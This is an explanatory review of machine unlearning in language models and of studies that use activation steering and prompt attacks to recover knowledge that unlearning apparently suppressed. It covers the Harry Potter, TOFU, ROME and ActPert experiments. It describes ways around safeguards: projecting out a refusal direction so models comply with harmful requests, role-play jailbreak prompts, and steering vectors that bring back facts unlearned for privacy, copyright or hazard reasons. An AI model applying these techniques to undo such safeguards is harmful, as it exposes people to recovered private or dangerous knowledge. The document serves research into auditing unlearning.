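# Recovering unlearned knowledge from language models with activation steering

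## Unlearning, activations and steering vectors

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques for making a trained model lose something it learned, such as a person's details, the text of a novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. In large language models, developers usually do this by training the finished model a little further, so that it stops giving certain answers but otherwise works as before. Activation steering changes a model's output without any training, by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Steering has sometimes brought back facts that an unlearned model no longer gave, which raises the question of whether unlearning had removed those facts or had only kept the model from stating them.

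### Why developers unlearn

Language models memorize parts of their training text, including some personal information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the example of a model that outputs social security numbers, and cite European and Californian privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them.

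Copyright is another motive for unlearning. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) studies requests that a model stop reproducing a song or a book. The person making the request can't know which documents in a trillion-token training corpus taught the model that text. Searching the corpus for matching wording often found data that worked poorly for unlearning. When the researchers chose the data with the evaluation in mind, the model almost completely stopped reproducing the work, but it also got worse on material nobody had asked to remove.

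Another use of unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get past the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) proposes unlearning as a stronger safeguard, since a jailbroken model can't reveal what it no longer contains.

The thorough way to meet any of these demands is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch, but this is too expensive to do on request. Unlearning approximates retraining at a lower cost. It starts from the original model, which still outputs the facts in question, and produces an unlearned model. The forget set is the data the model should lose, and the retain set is data it should keep. Ideally, the unlearned model would match a never-trained reference model, which is a comparable model that never saw the forget set.

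Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should be reserved for attempts to match a model retrained without the forget set. On their definition, unlearning succeeds to the extent that nobody can tell the two models apart. Much of what researchers call unlearning has a vaguer target. For example, if a model must "forget" that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Retraining can't settle that, because the answer depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Most researchers still use the word broadly.

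### Suppression and removal

After unlearning, researchers typically ask the model about the forget set and count its failures. A model can fail to state a fact because the fact is no longer in its weights (the numbers set during training), which is called removal, or because the fact is still there but the model doesn't express it, which is called suppression. A single wrong answer isn't enough to tell which has happened.

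Suppression could arise from the way a model generates text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and, in the simplest setup, picks the most likely one. Unlearning might move the right answer from first place to second while barely lowering its probability. Maini and colleagues call this an illusion of forgetting.

Changing the wording or language of a question is often enough to expose knowledge that a model has apparently unlearned. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes a model that had apparently unlearned Harry Potter but, when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was, answered in Russian that he was a character from J.K. Rowling's novels. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which simple paraphrases raised unlearned models' scores tenfold. Yoon and colleagues add the case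 of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. This rounding has brought "forgotten" material back, even though it can't teach a model anything about the forget set.

A very low score after unlearning can be a warning sign. Maini and colleagues tested the language model Llama-2-7B on questions about a set of invented authors, before and after training it on facts about them. They used ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.36 before training, because even an ignorant answer shares words and phrasing with the correct one, and 0.98 afterward. An unlearned model that refuses every question can score close to zero, but plausible wrong answers would be more like those of a model that never learned the facts.

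*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between suppression and true forgetting, where unlearning has weakened the knowledge without eliminating it. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), notes in its conclusion that a method that more reliably keeps a model from expressing knowledge isn't necessarily closer to removing it.

### Layers and activations

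Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. It then processes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. In a model with seven billion weights, each vector is a few thousand numbers long. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

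A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations differ for every prompt. Unlearning, in the sense used here, changes the weights, but steering changes only the activations during a run. Each layer builds on the one before, so a change at layer 12, for example, affects every later layer and the output.

Layers also differ, at least roughly, in what they do. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier work in which low layers deal mostly with the surface of the text and deeper layers with meaning and control of the output. In multilingual models, the middle layers seem to use concepts shared across languages, which later layers turn into words of a particular language. An intervention can therefore work at one layer but have no effect at another.

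### How steering works

Let h be the activation for some token at some layer. Steering replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. A positive α pushes the activation along v, and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. The person steering also has to choose the layer or layers, and whether to alter every token or only some.

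The commonest recipe for v is a difference of means. Take two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in one respect, run both through the model, and record the activations at the chosen layer, often at the last token of each prompt. Then

v = (mean activation over A) − (mean activation over B)

Features the two sets share, such as language, length or question format, should largely cancel, leaving the difference between them. This works better when the sets are carefully matched. If all the prompts in A are questions and all those in B are statements, v will include that difference too.

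A prompt-contrast vector is the difference between one model's activations on two kinds of prompt. The same subtraction can be done between two models' activations on the same prompts, for example the original model's mean minus the unlearned model's, which gives a model-contrast vector. Because the prompts are the same, the difference reflects the effect of the unlearning training.

Activation steering is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in its activation space. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find good support for the weak version, that some concepts are encoded this way, and much less for the claim that all of them are. A particular fact may therefore not have its own direction.

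Projection is a different operation with the same ingredients. It removes the part of the activation that lies along v and adds nothing:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / |v|²) v

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and v were (1, 0). Adding 2v to the activation (3, 4) gives (5, 4), and adding it to (−1, 4) gives (1, 4), so every activation moves by the same amount. Projecting out v turns both activations into (0, 4). Projection has no strength to tune and doesn't change an activation that has no component along v. If unlearning had added a signal meaning roughly "don't answer this", a researcher could try to cancel it by subtracting a fixed amount or remove it by projection. Subtraction might push the component along v past zero, which projection can't do, but projection also can't add anything that is missing.

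When steering by addition, the strength is hard to choose because too little changes nothing and too much ruins the text. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) write in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that the usual practice is to try a range of values and keep the one whose outputs a human or another model rates highest. This affects how to interpret recovery experiments, because someone who tries many strengths and reports the best has had many chances to succeed. Strengths also aren't comparable across studies, since some researchers rescale v to length one and others don't.

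In 2023 Turner and colleagues described activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the activations while the model continues other text. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averages the difference over many pairs of prompts to reduce the effect of any one pair's quirks. The same year, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. Projecting it out made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal resembles unlearning in that the model may still be able to produce an answer that it does not give.

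Researchers now use steering to change sentiment, persona, refusal and much else. Hsu and colleagues tested it on eleven tasks, from step-by-step arithmetic to translation, and got better results when they computed the steering strength from each activation than when they fixed it in advance. They also found that, with strength computed this way, a random direction could steer the model on several tasks, though generally less well than a direction taken from data. Anyone who claims that a particular vector recovers a fact should therefore also test a random vector of equal size, which is called a random-direction control. Steering is also now a standard way to attack unlearned models. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tests it alongside adversarial prompts and attempts to detect whether a text was in the training data.

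### The unlearning methods

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the correct next token less probable on the forget set. The method has no built-in stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that the updates stay about as large after the model has lost the answer, so the weights keep drifting and the model soon produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

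**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. For each forget-set answer, it compares the probability p that the model now assigns with the probability p₀ that the original model assigned, and minimizes the average of

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant. Once p has fallen well below p₀, the expression is close to zero and the push fades. As β approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that collapse comes exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

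**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) came out of work on training chatbots from human preferences. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For unlearning, Xiang and colleagues use some version of "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. The resulting model declines politely, whereas gradient ascent might make it produce incoherent text. Yoon and colleagues see this as training the model to abstain rather than deleting what it knows, and the objective requires only that it abstain.

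**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU), from Li and colleagues, targets a model's activations instead of its answers. It trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text, at one chosen layer, towards a fixed random vector multiplied by a constant, while a second loss term keeps its activations on harmless text close to their original values. On hazardous text, the later layers then receive something close to noise. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in every token it generates, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. In practice RMU updates the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues remark that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

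Eldan and Russinovich used **training on replaced text** in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023). They fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter material in which generic continuations replaced the ones expected from the books, so the model learned to give the generic ones instead. Yoon and colleagues class this with knowledge editing because it replaces the old answer with a new one.

**ROME** (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, is the narrowest of these methods. It changes a single fact by making a small, calculated change to one weight matrix. For example, an edited model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome instead of Paris. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to locate and rewrite facts, not to protect privacy, but it gives a clear example of a model that states something false where it used to state something true.

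### The test sets

TOFU, the benchmark from Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 wrote the biographies from randomly chosen attributes. Researchers first train a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can have learned about them only from this training, and researchers can easily make a reference model by training another copy on only the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues then compare how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model favor true answers over false ones, and apply a statistical test to the difference. With two authors to forget, none of the four methods they tried produced a model that passed as one never trained on them. This controlled setup is less realistic, because a model may store a few thousand question-answer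 pairs learned briefly at the end of training quite differently from facts that appeared in thousands of documents.

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues left out truly dangerous material and asked about its precursors, neighbors and components. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. RMU lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by one percentage point. Multiple-choice scores are limited evidence of recovery because a model can pick the right letter without being able to write out the answer, and a gain of a few points may mean very little. There is also no model retrained without the hazardous knowledge for comparison.

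The Harry Potter questions come from the project of the same name, whose original list has about 300 prompts for the model to complete. Given "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model continued with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and the unlearned model with "a talking cat and a dragon". Because the knowledge is real and widespread, the test is more realistic than TOFU but harder to interpret. Maini and colleagues question what it would mean to forget something so famous. A fair baseline for ignorance is also hard to find, though *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) approximates one with a separate model whose developers had left the novels out of its training data.

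### The access that steering needs

Steering a model requires the ability to read its activations and alter them partway through a computation, which Bartoszcze and colleagues call white-box access. Ordinary chat users see only text, and API customers may also see token probabilities, but neither can read or alter hidden states. The developer can, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, where a few lines of code can add a vector at a given layer.

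A prompt-contrast vector can be built from the unlearned model alone, but a model-contrast vector also requires the original model. The developer has both models, and an outsider may too if the unlearned model is a modified version of one that is already public.

*DETER* (2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model directly on the subject it was meant to unlearn. This may well be simpler for an attacker, but it is poor evidence of what the unlearned model still contained, because the fine-tuning could have taught it the facts again. Researchers who want to know what an unlearned model still contains have turned to steering because it doesn't change the weights.

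## Steering with anonymized prompts: the Harry Potter experiment

In *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) were the first to steer an unlearned model to recover lost facts. Earlier attacks counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in a list of candidates, which is little use to someone who doesn't already know which candidate is right. The new method was meant to identify the right one as well. The paper, presented as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI, reports three small experiments with very different results.

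### Building the vector

The researchers started with a question about the unlearned topic, such as "Who is the ghost of Gryffindor house in the Harry Potter series?" They replaced the names that identify the novels with neutral ones, producing "Who is the ghost of Braveheart house in the Caleb Mitchell series?" This kept the grammar and the kind of answer the same but removed the connection to Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to generate 5 to 25 substitutes for each identifying name, place or creature. For questions with several such terms, they used every combination of substitutes, so two terms with five substitutes each would give 25 anonymized prompts.

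They then ran the real question and its anonymized versions through the unlearned model. Each prompt ended with the beginning of an answer, worded so that the next token should be the first token of the fact itself. After "Harry Potter's best friend is", for instance, the next token should begin the name "Ron". At that point they recorded the activations and calculated

Sₗ(Q) = Aₗ(Q) − (1/N) Σₙ Aₗ(Qₙ*)

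where Aₗ(Q) is the activation at layer l for the real question Q, Q₁* to Q_N* are its N anonymized versions, and Sₗ(Q) is the steering vector. This is a prompt-contrast vector, with a single prompt on one side of the subtraction and an average on the other. Building it takes only the unlearned model, which is why later researchers reused the method for audits.

To steer, the researchers multiplied the vector by a strength and added it to the activations only while the model generated the first token of its answer. They chose that token because they had recorded activations at the same position, and because earlier work had found that the first token strongly influences everything after it.

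The formula gives each question its own vector. Seyitoğlu and colleagues call this the local version. In the global version, they average the local vectors of all the questions and use that average for every question. An attacker would need a whole set of questions on the topic to compute the average, so the researchers considered the local version more realistic and used it for their main experiment.

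Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have only three numbers. The real question gives (3, 1, 4), and three anonymized versions give (1, 2, 6), (2, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 4). The anonymized mean is (1, 1, 5), so the local vector is (3, 1, 4) − (1, 1, 5) = (2, 0, −1). With a strength of 2, steering adds (4, 0, −2), and the activation becomes (7, 1, 2). If a second question had the local vector (0, 2, −1), the global vector would be (1, 1, −1).

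In this example, the real question's activation began (2, 0, −1) away from the anonymized mean and ended (6, 0, −3) away from it, three times as far in the same direction. That follows from the formula. If M is the anonymized mean and α the strength, then adding the local vector at the layer it came from gives

A + α(A − M) = M + (1 + α)(A − M)

The method therefore uses only the unlearned model, amplifying whatever difference the real names still make to its activations. If unlearning had removed that difference, the vector would be zero and steering would have no effect.

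### Scoring the answers

For each question, the researchers sampled 2,000 answers with steering and 2,000 without. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 2. This high value gives unlikely tokens a much better chance, although the model could still choose only among its 40 most probable tokens. They stopped each answer after 10 tokens, or after 50 in the TOFU experiment. An answer counted as correct if it contained a keyword that revealed the fact, so both "Ron" and "Ron Weasley" counted for Harry's best male friend. The correct-answer frequency is the share of answers that were correct.

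A higher correct-answer frequency doesn't necessarily help an attacker, who will guess whichever word comes up most often. Seyitoğlu and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by how often its most frequent word appeared across all the sampled answers, leaving out common words such as "the". They then calculated the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer outscores every wrong one.

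The counts in the following table are invented. In this example, each of the 2,000 answers is a single name, and each of the "other" names is rarer than "Ron".

| Invented case | Ron | Tom | Jack | Other names | Most frequent | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 | 300 | 200 | 1,440 | Tom | 0.74 |
| Steering raises "Ron" only | 240 | 300 | 200 | 1,260 | Tom | 0.83 |
| Steering also lowers "Tom" and "Jack" | 240 | 150 | 100 | 1,510 | Ron | 1.00 |

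Steering raises the frequency of the correct answer from 3% to 12% in both of the lower rows, but the attacker guesses right only when "Ron" is more frequent than "Tom". When it is, the guess is right even though 88% of the answers are still wrong. The AUC can also be fairly high when the attacker guesses wrong. In the top row, "Ron" outscores 1,440 of the 1,940 wrong answers, which gives an AUC of 0.74, but the attacker would still guess "Tom".

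### Harry Potter: 62 questions

For the main experiment, Seyitoğlu and colleagues used the public model from *Who's Harry Potter?*, an unlearned version of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their 62 "who" and "what" questions build on a set from *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), where the unlearned model named Harry's best friends as Sarah and Tom and his sport as "Questing". They chose questions that the original model answered easily, so that wrong answers would result from unlearning rather than from gaps in the original model's knowledge.

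Seyitoğlu and colleagues added the local vector just before the model's last layer, with a strength of 2. The AUC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering, so steering closed about three quarters of the gap. The correct-answer frequency rose on many questions, sometimes by a lot, and fell slightly on a few. The plot of these frequencies ends at 0.40, so even on the best questions most of the sampled answers were wrong. This is partly because of the high temperature, which would lower the frequency for any model that knew the answer.

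The result is good evidence that the unlearned model still held information about these answers, because the steering vector came from that model's own activations on questions that didn't contain them. Only one layer was left to run after steering, so steering probably shifted the probabilities among answers that were already candidates rather than helping the model retrieve anything.

The unlearned model leaked some of this information even without steering, as its AUC of 0.75 indicates. Its developers had also noticed a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts, though it placed the school in a nonexistent "Harry Hex" series. By the developers' measure, the model's familiarity with the books had dropped from 0.290 to 0.007. But they had judged one completion per prompt, and sampling 2,000 times at a high temperature produces answers that would almost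 never appear in a single completion.

It is less clear how well the method singles out the right answer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues give one AUC per model across all 62 questions, but don't report how often the most frequent word was the correct answer, which would have directly measured how often an attacker would succeed. They also tried various strengths and layers and mention no held-out test questions, so the AUC of 0.92 may be somewhat too high.

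They report no random-direction control either. They compared steering only with no steering, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.75 to 0.92 depended on this particular vector. If unlearning had put "Tom" just ahead of "Ron", a push in almost any direction might sometimes reverse the order. Xiang and colleagues ran this control in their steering experiments on TOFU. Random vectors produced small gains, perhaps because a large enough disturbance dilutes the effect of unlearning, but the real vectors produced much larger ones. A random push is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise in the Harry Potter experiment, but it might explain some of it.

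Not every steering vector works on this model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used vectors derived from weight differences and recovered some references to Harry Potter, but the steered model named the author as "R.L. Rowling".

### TOFU: 40 questions

The second experiment used Phi-1.5, a much smaller model with 1.3 billion weights, which the creators of TOFU had fine-tuned on their invented authors. Seyitoğlu and colleagues used the benchmark's code to make it unlearn two of these authors, and turned the 40 questions about them into keyword questions. Steering left the frequency of correct answers unchanged or lowered it on almost all of these questions.

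This failure doesn't show that the facts were gone. Xiang and colleagues later recovered TOFU facts from two larger models with a model-contrast vector. There may also have been less to recover in Phi-1.5 from the start. Maini and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the word overlap between Phi-1.5's answers and the correct ones from 0.44 to 0.87, a smaller gain than Llama-2-7B made. The Harry Potter steering experiment used only questions that the original model could easily answer, but the researchers describe no such selection for TOFU.

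They also don't say which unlearning algorithm they used. The TOFU paper offers four. Three lower the probability of the correct answers, with or without some protection for the retain set, and the fourth trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The choice could matter a great deal for this kind of steering. If a model has learned to decline whenever a certain author's name comes up, the difference between the real and the anonymized question would include whatever triggers the refusal, and adding it back could make the model decline more firmly. Nobody has tested whether this happened, but it would be consistent with steering sometimes making matters worse.

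### ROME: 20 edited facts

In the last experiment, the researchers used ROME to replace 20 facts, such as a historical figure's nationality or mother tongue, in GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion weights. Many of the answers were a single token, so instead of sampling, they looked at the probabilities of the 40 most likely next tokens. They show these probabilities for the prompts "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is" and "Tapio Kantanen is a citizen of".

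In both cases, steering shifted probability from the false answer that ROME had planted and spread it more evenly over other tokens, but it didn't restore the true answer. Korean was among the top tokens for the first prompt, but so were Japanese, Chinese and English. For the second, Finland appeared alongside Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Seyitoğlu and colleagues conclude that the model based its answers on the sound of the names, without recognizing the people.

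The missing control is a bigger problem here than in the Harry Potter experiment, because a large push in an arbitrary direction could also flatten the probabilities. It is also odd that the false answer became less likely. ROME ties that answer to the person's name, so the difference between the real and anonymized prompts should include a push towards it, and exaggerating the difference should make the answer more likely. The vector may therefore have acted mainly as a disturbance.

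### Do broad subjects have more links to restore?

Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the breadth of what each model had unlearned. Many things link Harry Potter to his best friend, including their school, adventures and conversations, and the model's training data covered these in books, scripts, articles and blog posts. On this account, unlearning cuts the connections between the parts of this world, and steering towards Harry Potter restores enough of them for the model to find the answer. An invented author's birthplace comes from one simple sentence, so if unlearning has removed that connection, steering towards the author doesn't help because no other connection leads to the birthplace. A ROME edit is narrower still, as it replaces one fact.

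The Harry Potter model's developers had similarly described their aim as making the model forget the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", not the name itself.

But the three experiments differ in much more than breadth:

| | Harry Potter | TOFU | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion weights | Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | GPT2-XL, about 1.5 billion |
| Unlearning method | Training on replaced text | A TOFU algorithm, not named | Direct edit of one weight matrix |
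| Source of the facts | Pretraining | Brief fine-tuning | Pretraining |
| What the model unlearned | A fictional world | Two invented people | Single facts |
| Result of steering | AUC up from 0.75 to 0.92 | Correct answers no more frequent | False answer weaker, true one not restored |

Because each combination was tested in only one experiment, any of these differences could explain the outcome. Other studies have varied some of them separately, but none used steering. Those studies provide evidence about how hard it is to unlearn a fact or how easily prompts bring it out, but only indirect evidence about what a steering vector can recover.

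*How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) supports the idea of links. With every method tested, facts with many connections to other facts in the dataset were harder to unlearn cleanly than facts with few. For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, one score rose from 43.0 to 57.6 as the network of facts became denser. A higher score means that unlearning separated the forget set from the retain set less well.

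Broad subjects also appear more often in training data, and repetition can itself make facts harder to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. Some people's biographies appeared ten times as often as others, in varying wording, but each person had the same kinds of attributes and so roughly the same number of links. The researchers then used gradient ascent to make the models unlearn the answers to questions about these people, and accuracy fell below 20% for both groups. But when they gave one of the models the beginning of a biography, it completed the missing detail about 20 percentage points more often for the people it had seen more. They found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, a larger model, with real facts such as the capitals of countries. The number of texts about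 Harry Potter could therefore have made those facts durable, regardless of how many links there were between them.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested the role of links more directly. They built a network of 1,296 characters, places and other entities from the seven Harry Potter novels, linking those that appear together, and another for US senators. They scored each prompt by how well connected its entities were. Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts tended to get more correct answers, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51 across four models. After training on replaced text, the method behind the Harry Potter model, the correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other outputs, it was negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so higher-scoring prompts tended to get fewer correct answers.

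Shah and colleagues also rewrote poorly connected prompts to name more entities while asking for the same fact. Correct answers rose from 11% to 69% in models trained on replaced text, but fell from 13% to 4% in models trained with gradient ascent. The added names are also hints, which may account for part of the rise but are unlikely to have caused the fall on their own.

These results make the breadth explanation more plausible for the Harry Potter model but less plausible as a general rule, since many links seem to help recovery after one kind of unlearning and hurt it after another. At least one of TOFU's four algorithms is closely related to the gradient ascent method that Shah and colleagues used. If Seyitoğlu and colleagues used that algorithm, a broader subject might not have improved their TOFU result.

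Another possible reason is how the model learned the facts. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that unlearning affects people and things introduced by fine-tuning more than those learned in pretraining. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found the same in two models that process both images and text. They compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, under identical settings of negative preference optimization. Performance on the fine-tuned material dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the pretrained material declined much more slowly. Unlearning may therefore have come closer to removing the TOFU facts than the Harry Potter ones, leaving less for steering to recover. This can't explain the ROME result,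 because GPT2-XL had learned those facts in pretraining.

The strongest alternative to the breadth explanation is Eldan and Russinovich's method of unlearning Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms from the books and generic substitutes for them, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Tom" for Ron. They replaced the terms in the text with these substitutes, recorded what the original model predicted at each point, and adjusted the predictions using a second model further trained on the books. They then trained the original model to give the adjusted predictions for the real text, which taught it to respond to the real names roughly as it would to neutral ones.

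Anonymized steering does nearly the reverse of the unlearning training. The training was designed to shrink the difference between the model's responses to real and neutral names, while steering measures the difference that remains and enlarges it. The training took only about 150 steps. If it didn't remove the difference completely, the remainder would still point towards the original answers, and tripling it would bring some of them back. Neither gradient ascent nor ROME works by making real names look like neutral ones, so there is less reason to expect the same vector to undo them. The Harry Potter result could then come from a good match between one attack and one unlearning method, with breadth playing little part.

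A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model on TOFU's invented authors, make it unlearn two of them by training on replaced text, and apply the same steering. If the facts came back, narrowness could not have been the obstacle. Eldan and Russinovich also tried their method on a version of Phi-1.5 with the Harry Potter material added to its training data, and got results similar to those with Llama 2. Steering that version would test a broad subject in the same small model that Seyitoğlu and colleagues used for TOFU.

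## Audits that need only the unlearned model

Since the Harry Potter experiment, two groups have tried prompt-contrast vectors on dozens of unlearned models. Steering often raises the models' scores, but for different reasons. Another audit, of an unlearning method called LUNAR, contrasted prompts that a model refused with prompts it answered.

### Noise in place of anonymized names

Seyitoğlu and colleagues had to find neutral substitutes for every telling name. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, use random noise instead. Their method, ActPert (short for activation perturbation), alters the embeddings, which are the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. In "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?", it changes only the embeddings of the name:

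ê = e + γz

Here e is the embedding of one token of the name, z is a vector of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and γ is the noise level. Repeating this n times gives n versions of the question in which the name is blurred. The steering vector at layer k is

δₖ = Aₖ − (1/n) Σᵢ Âₖⁱ

where Aₖ is the activation for the unaltered question and Âₖⁱ the activation for the i-th noisy version. This is the anonymization formula with noisy copies in place of renamed ones. Chen and colleagues add the vector at every step of the answer, whereas Seyitoğlu and colleagues added theirs only at the first token. ActPert has no separate steering strength, so in effect α is 1, and steering doubles the activation's distance from the noisy average.

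Chen and colleagues compare this with work on refusal directions, and say it aims to make the model treat a sensitive question as a non-sensitive one. But the formula seems to do the opposite. Noise weakens the name's contribution, and adding δₖ pushes the activation away from the noisy versions, so it should strengthen that contribution. As with anonymized steering, the contribution could include a learned cue to refuse.

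The noise also averages zero, so if activations changed in proportion to it, the changes would cancel out over many noisy copies and the vector would vanish. Any vector that remains must come from nonlinear effects or, when there are few copies, from chance. Part of it may therefore be close to random, which makes a random-direction control especially important here, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

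They chose layer 12 and a noise level of 0.01. With earlier layers or more noise, the model tended to produce random characters, and with later layers ActPert recovered less. They published this comparison for four TOFU models, using the same questions as the audit. For a model that had unlearned two authors by gradient ascent, the score was 0.503 without steering, 0.394 with steering at layer 6, 0.590 at layer 12 and 0.543 at layer 21. Because the chosen settings did well on these same questions, the TOFU results are probably a little too favorable.

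### ActPert against simple prompts

Chen and colleagues audited 34 unlearned models. One was the public Harry Potter model, nine had unlearned TOFU authors, and 24 had unlearned people from RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark about 200 famous people. They compared ActPert with several prompt attacks, including a prompt to role-play a machine that always obeys.

Each answer's score is the length of the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, divided by the length of the reference. The table gives some of the results when the model always chose the most likely next token. The RWKU rows are for Llama 3 8B.

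| Unlearned model | Original | Unlearned | With role-play | With ActPert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.650 |
| TOFU, 2 authors, gradient ascent | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.346 | 0.590 |
| TOFU, 10 authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| RWKU, 30 people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.538 |
| RWKU, 30 people, trained to refuse | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.525 |
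| RWKU, 30 people, NPO | 0.794 | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.941 |

ActPert closed about a fifth of the gap to the original model on Harry Potter, and the role-play prompt closed about half. There were only 35 questions, so ActPert's gain equals about three answers going from no overlap to complete overlap. Some of this knowledge was also easy to reach without an attack. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, the unlearned model answered that there was no such character, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it identified him as the headmaster.

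ActPert had little effect on most TOFU models. Scores rose for eight of the nine, but only the gradient ascent model in the table gained more than 0.05, and Chen and colleagues tested it on just 16 questions.

ActPert raised the score most on the Llama 3 model that had unlearned 30 people by gradient ascent, from 0.274 to 0.538. Role-play and example questions lowered this model's score, while optimized suffixes (strings added to the question to force an answer) raised it to between 0.40 and 0.44. But when Chen and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 2, ActPert raised the average score only from 0.214 to 0.252, compared with 0.789 for the original model. If steering had made the right answers much more probable, the sampled answers should have improved more.

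Role-play almost completely overcame refusals in the model trained to refuse questions about 30 people, but ActPert was much less effective. A possible explanation is that ActPert also strengthened the cue to refuse. With sampled answers, however, each method raised the average from 0.441 to about 0.64.

### Unlearned models that outscore the original

The last row of the table shows a problem with treating these scores as a measure of recovered knowledge. The NPO model scored 0.869 before any recovery attempt, while the original scored 0.794. Five of the 12 unlearned Llama 3 models outscored their original in this way, as did all 12 unlearned versions of Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. Training a model to forget facts about these people is unlikely to have improved its knowledge of them.

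The scoring rule is a more likely explanation. It divides by the length of the reference answer, so extra words carry no penalty and give an answer more chances to match. Suppose the reference is "Portland, Maine". The answer "Portland" is right but scores only 0.5, while "either Boston, Massachusetts, or Portland, Maine" scores 1. If unlearning or steering makes a model wordier, its score can rise even if its knowledge hasn't changed. ActPert raised the NPO model's score to 0.941, well above the original model's, so the increase can't all come from recovering lost facts.

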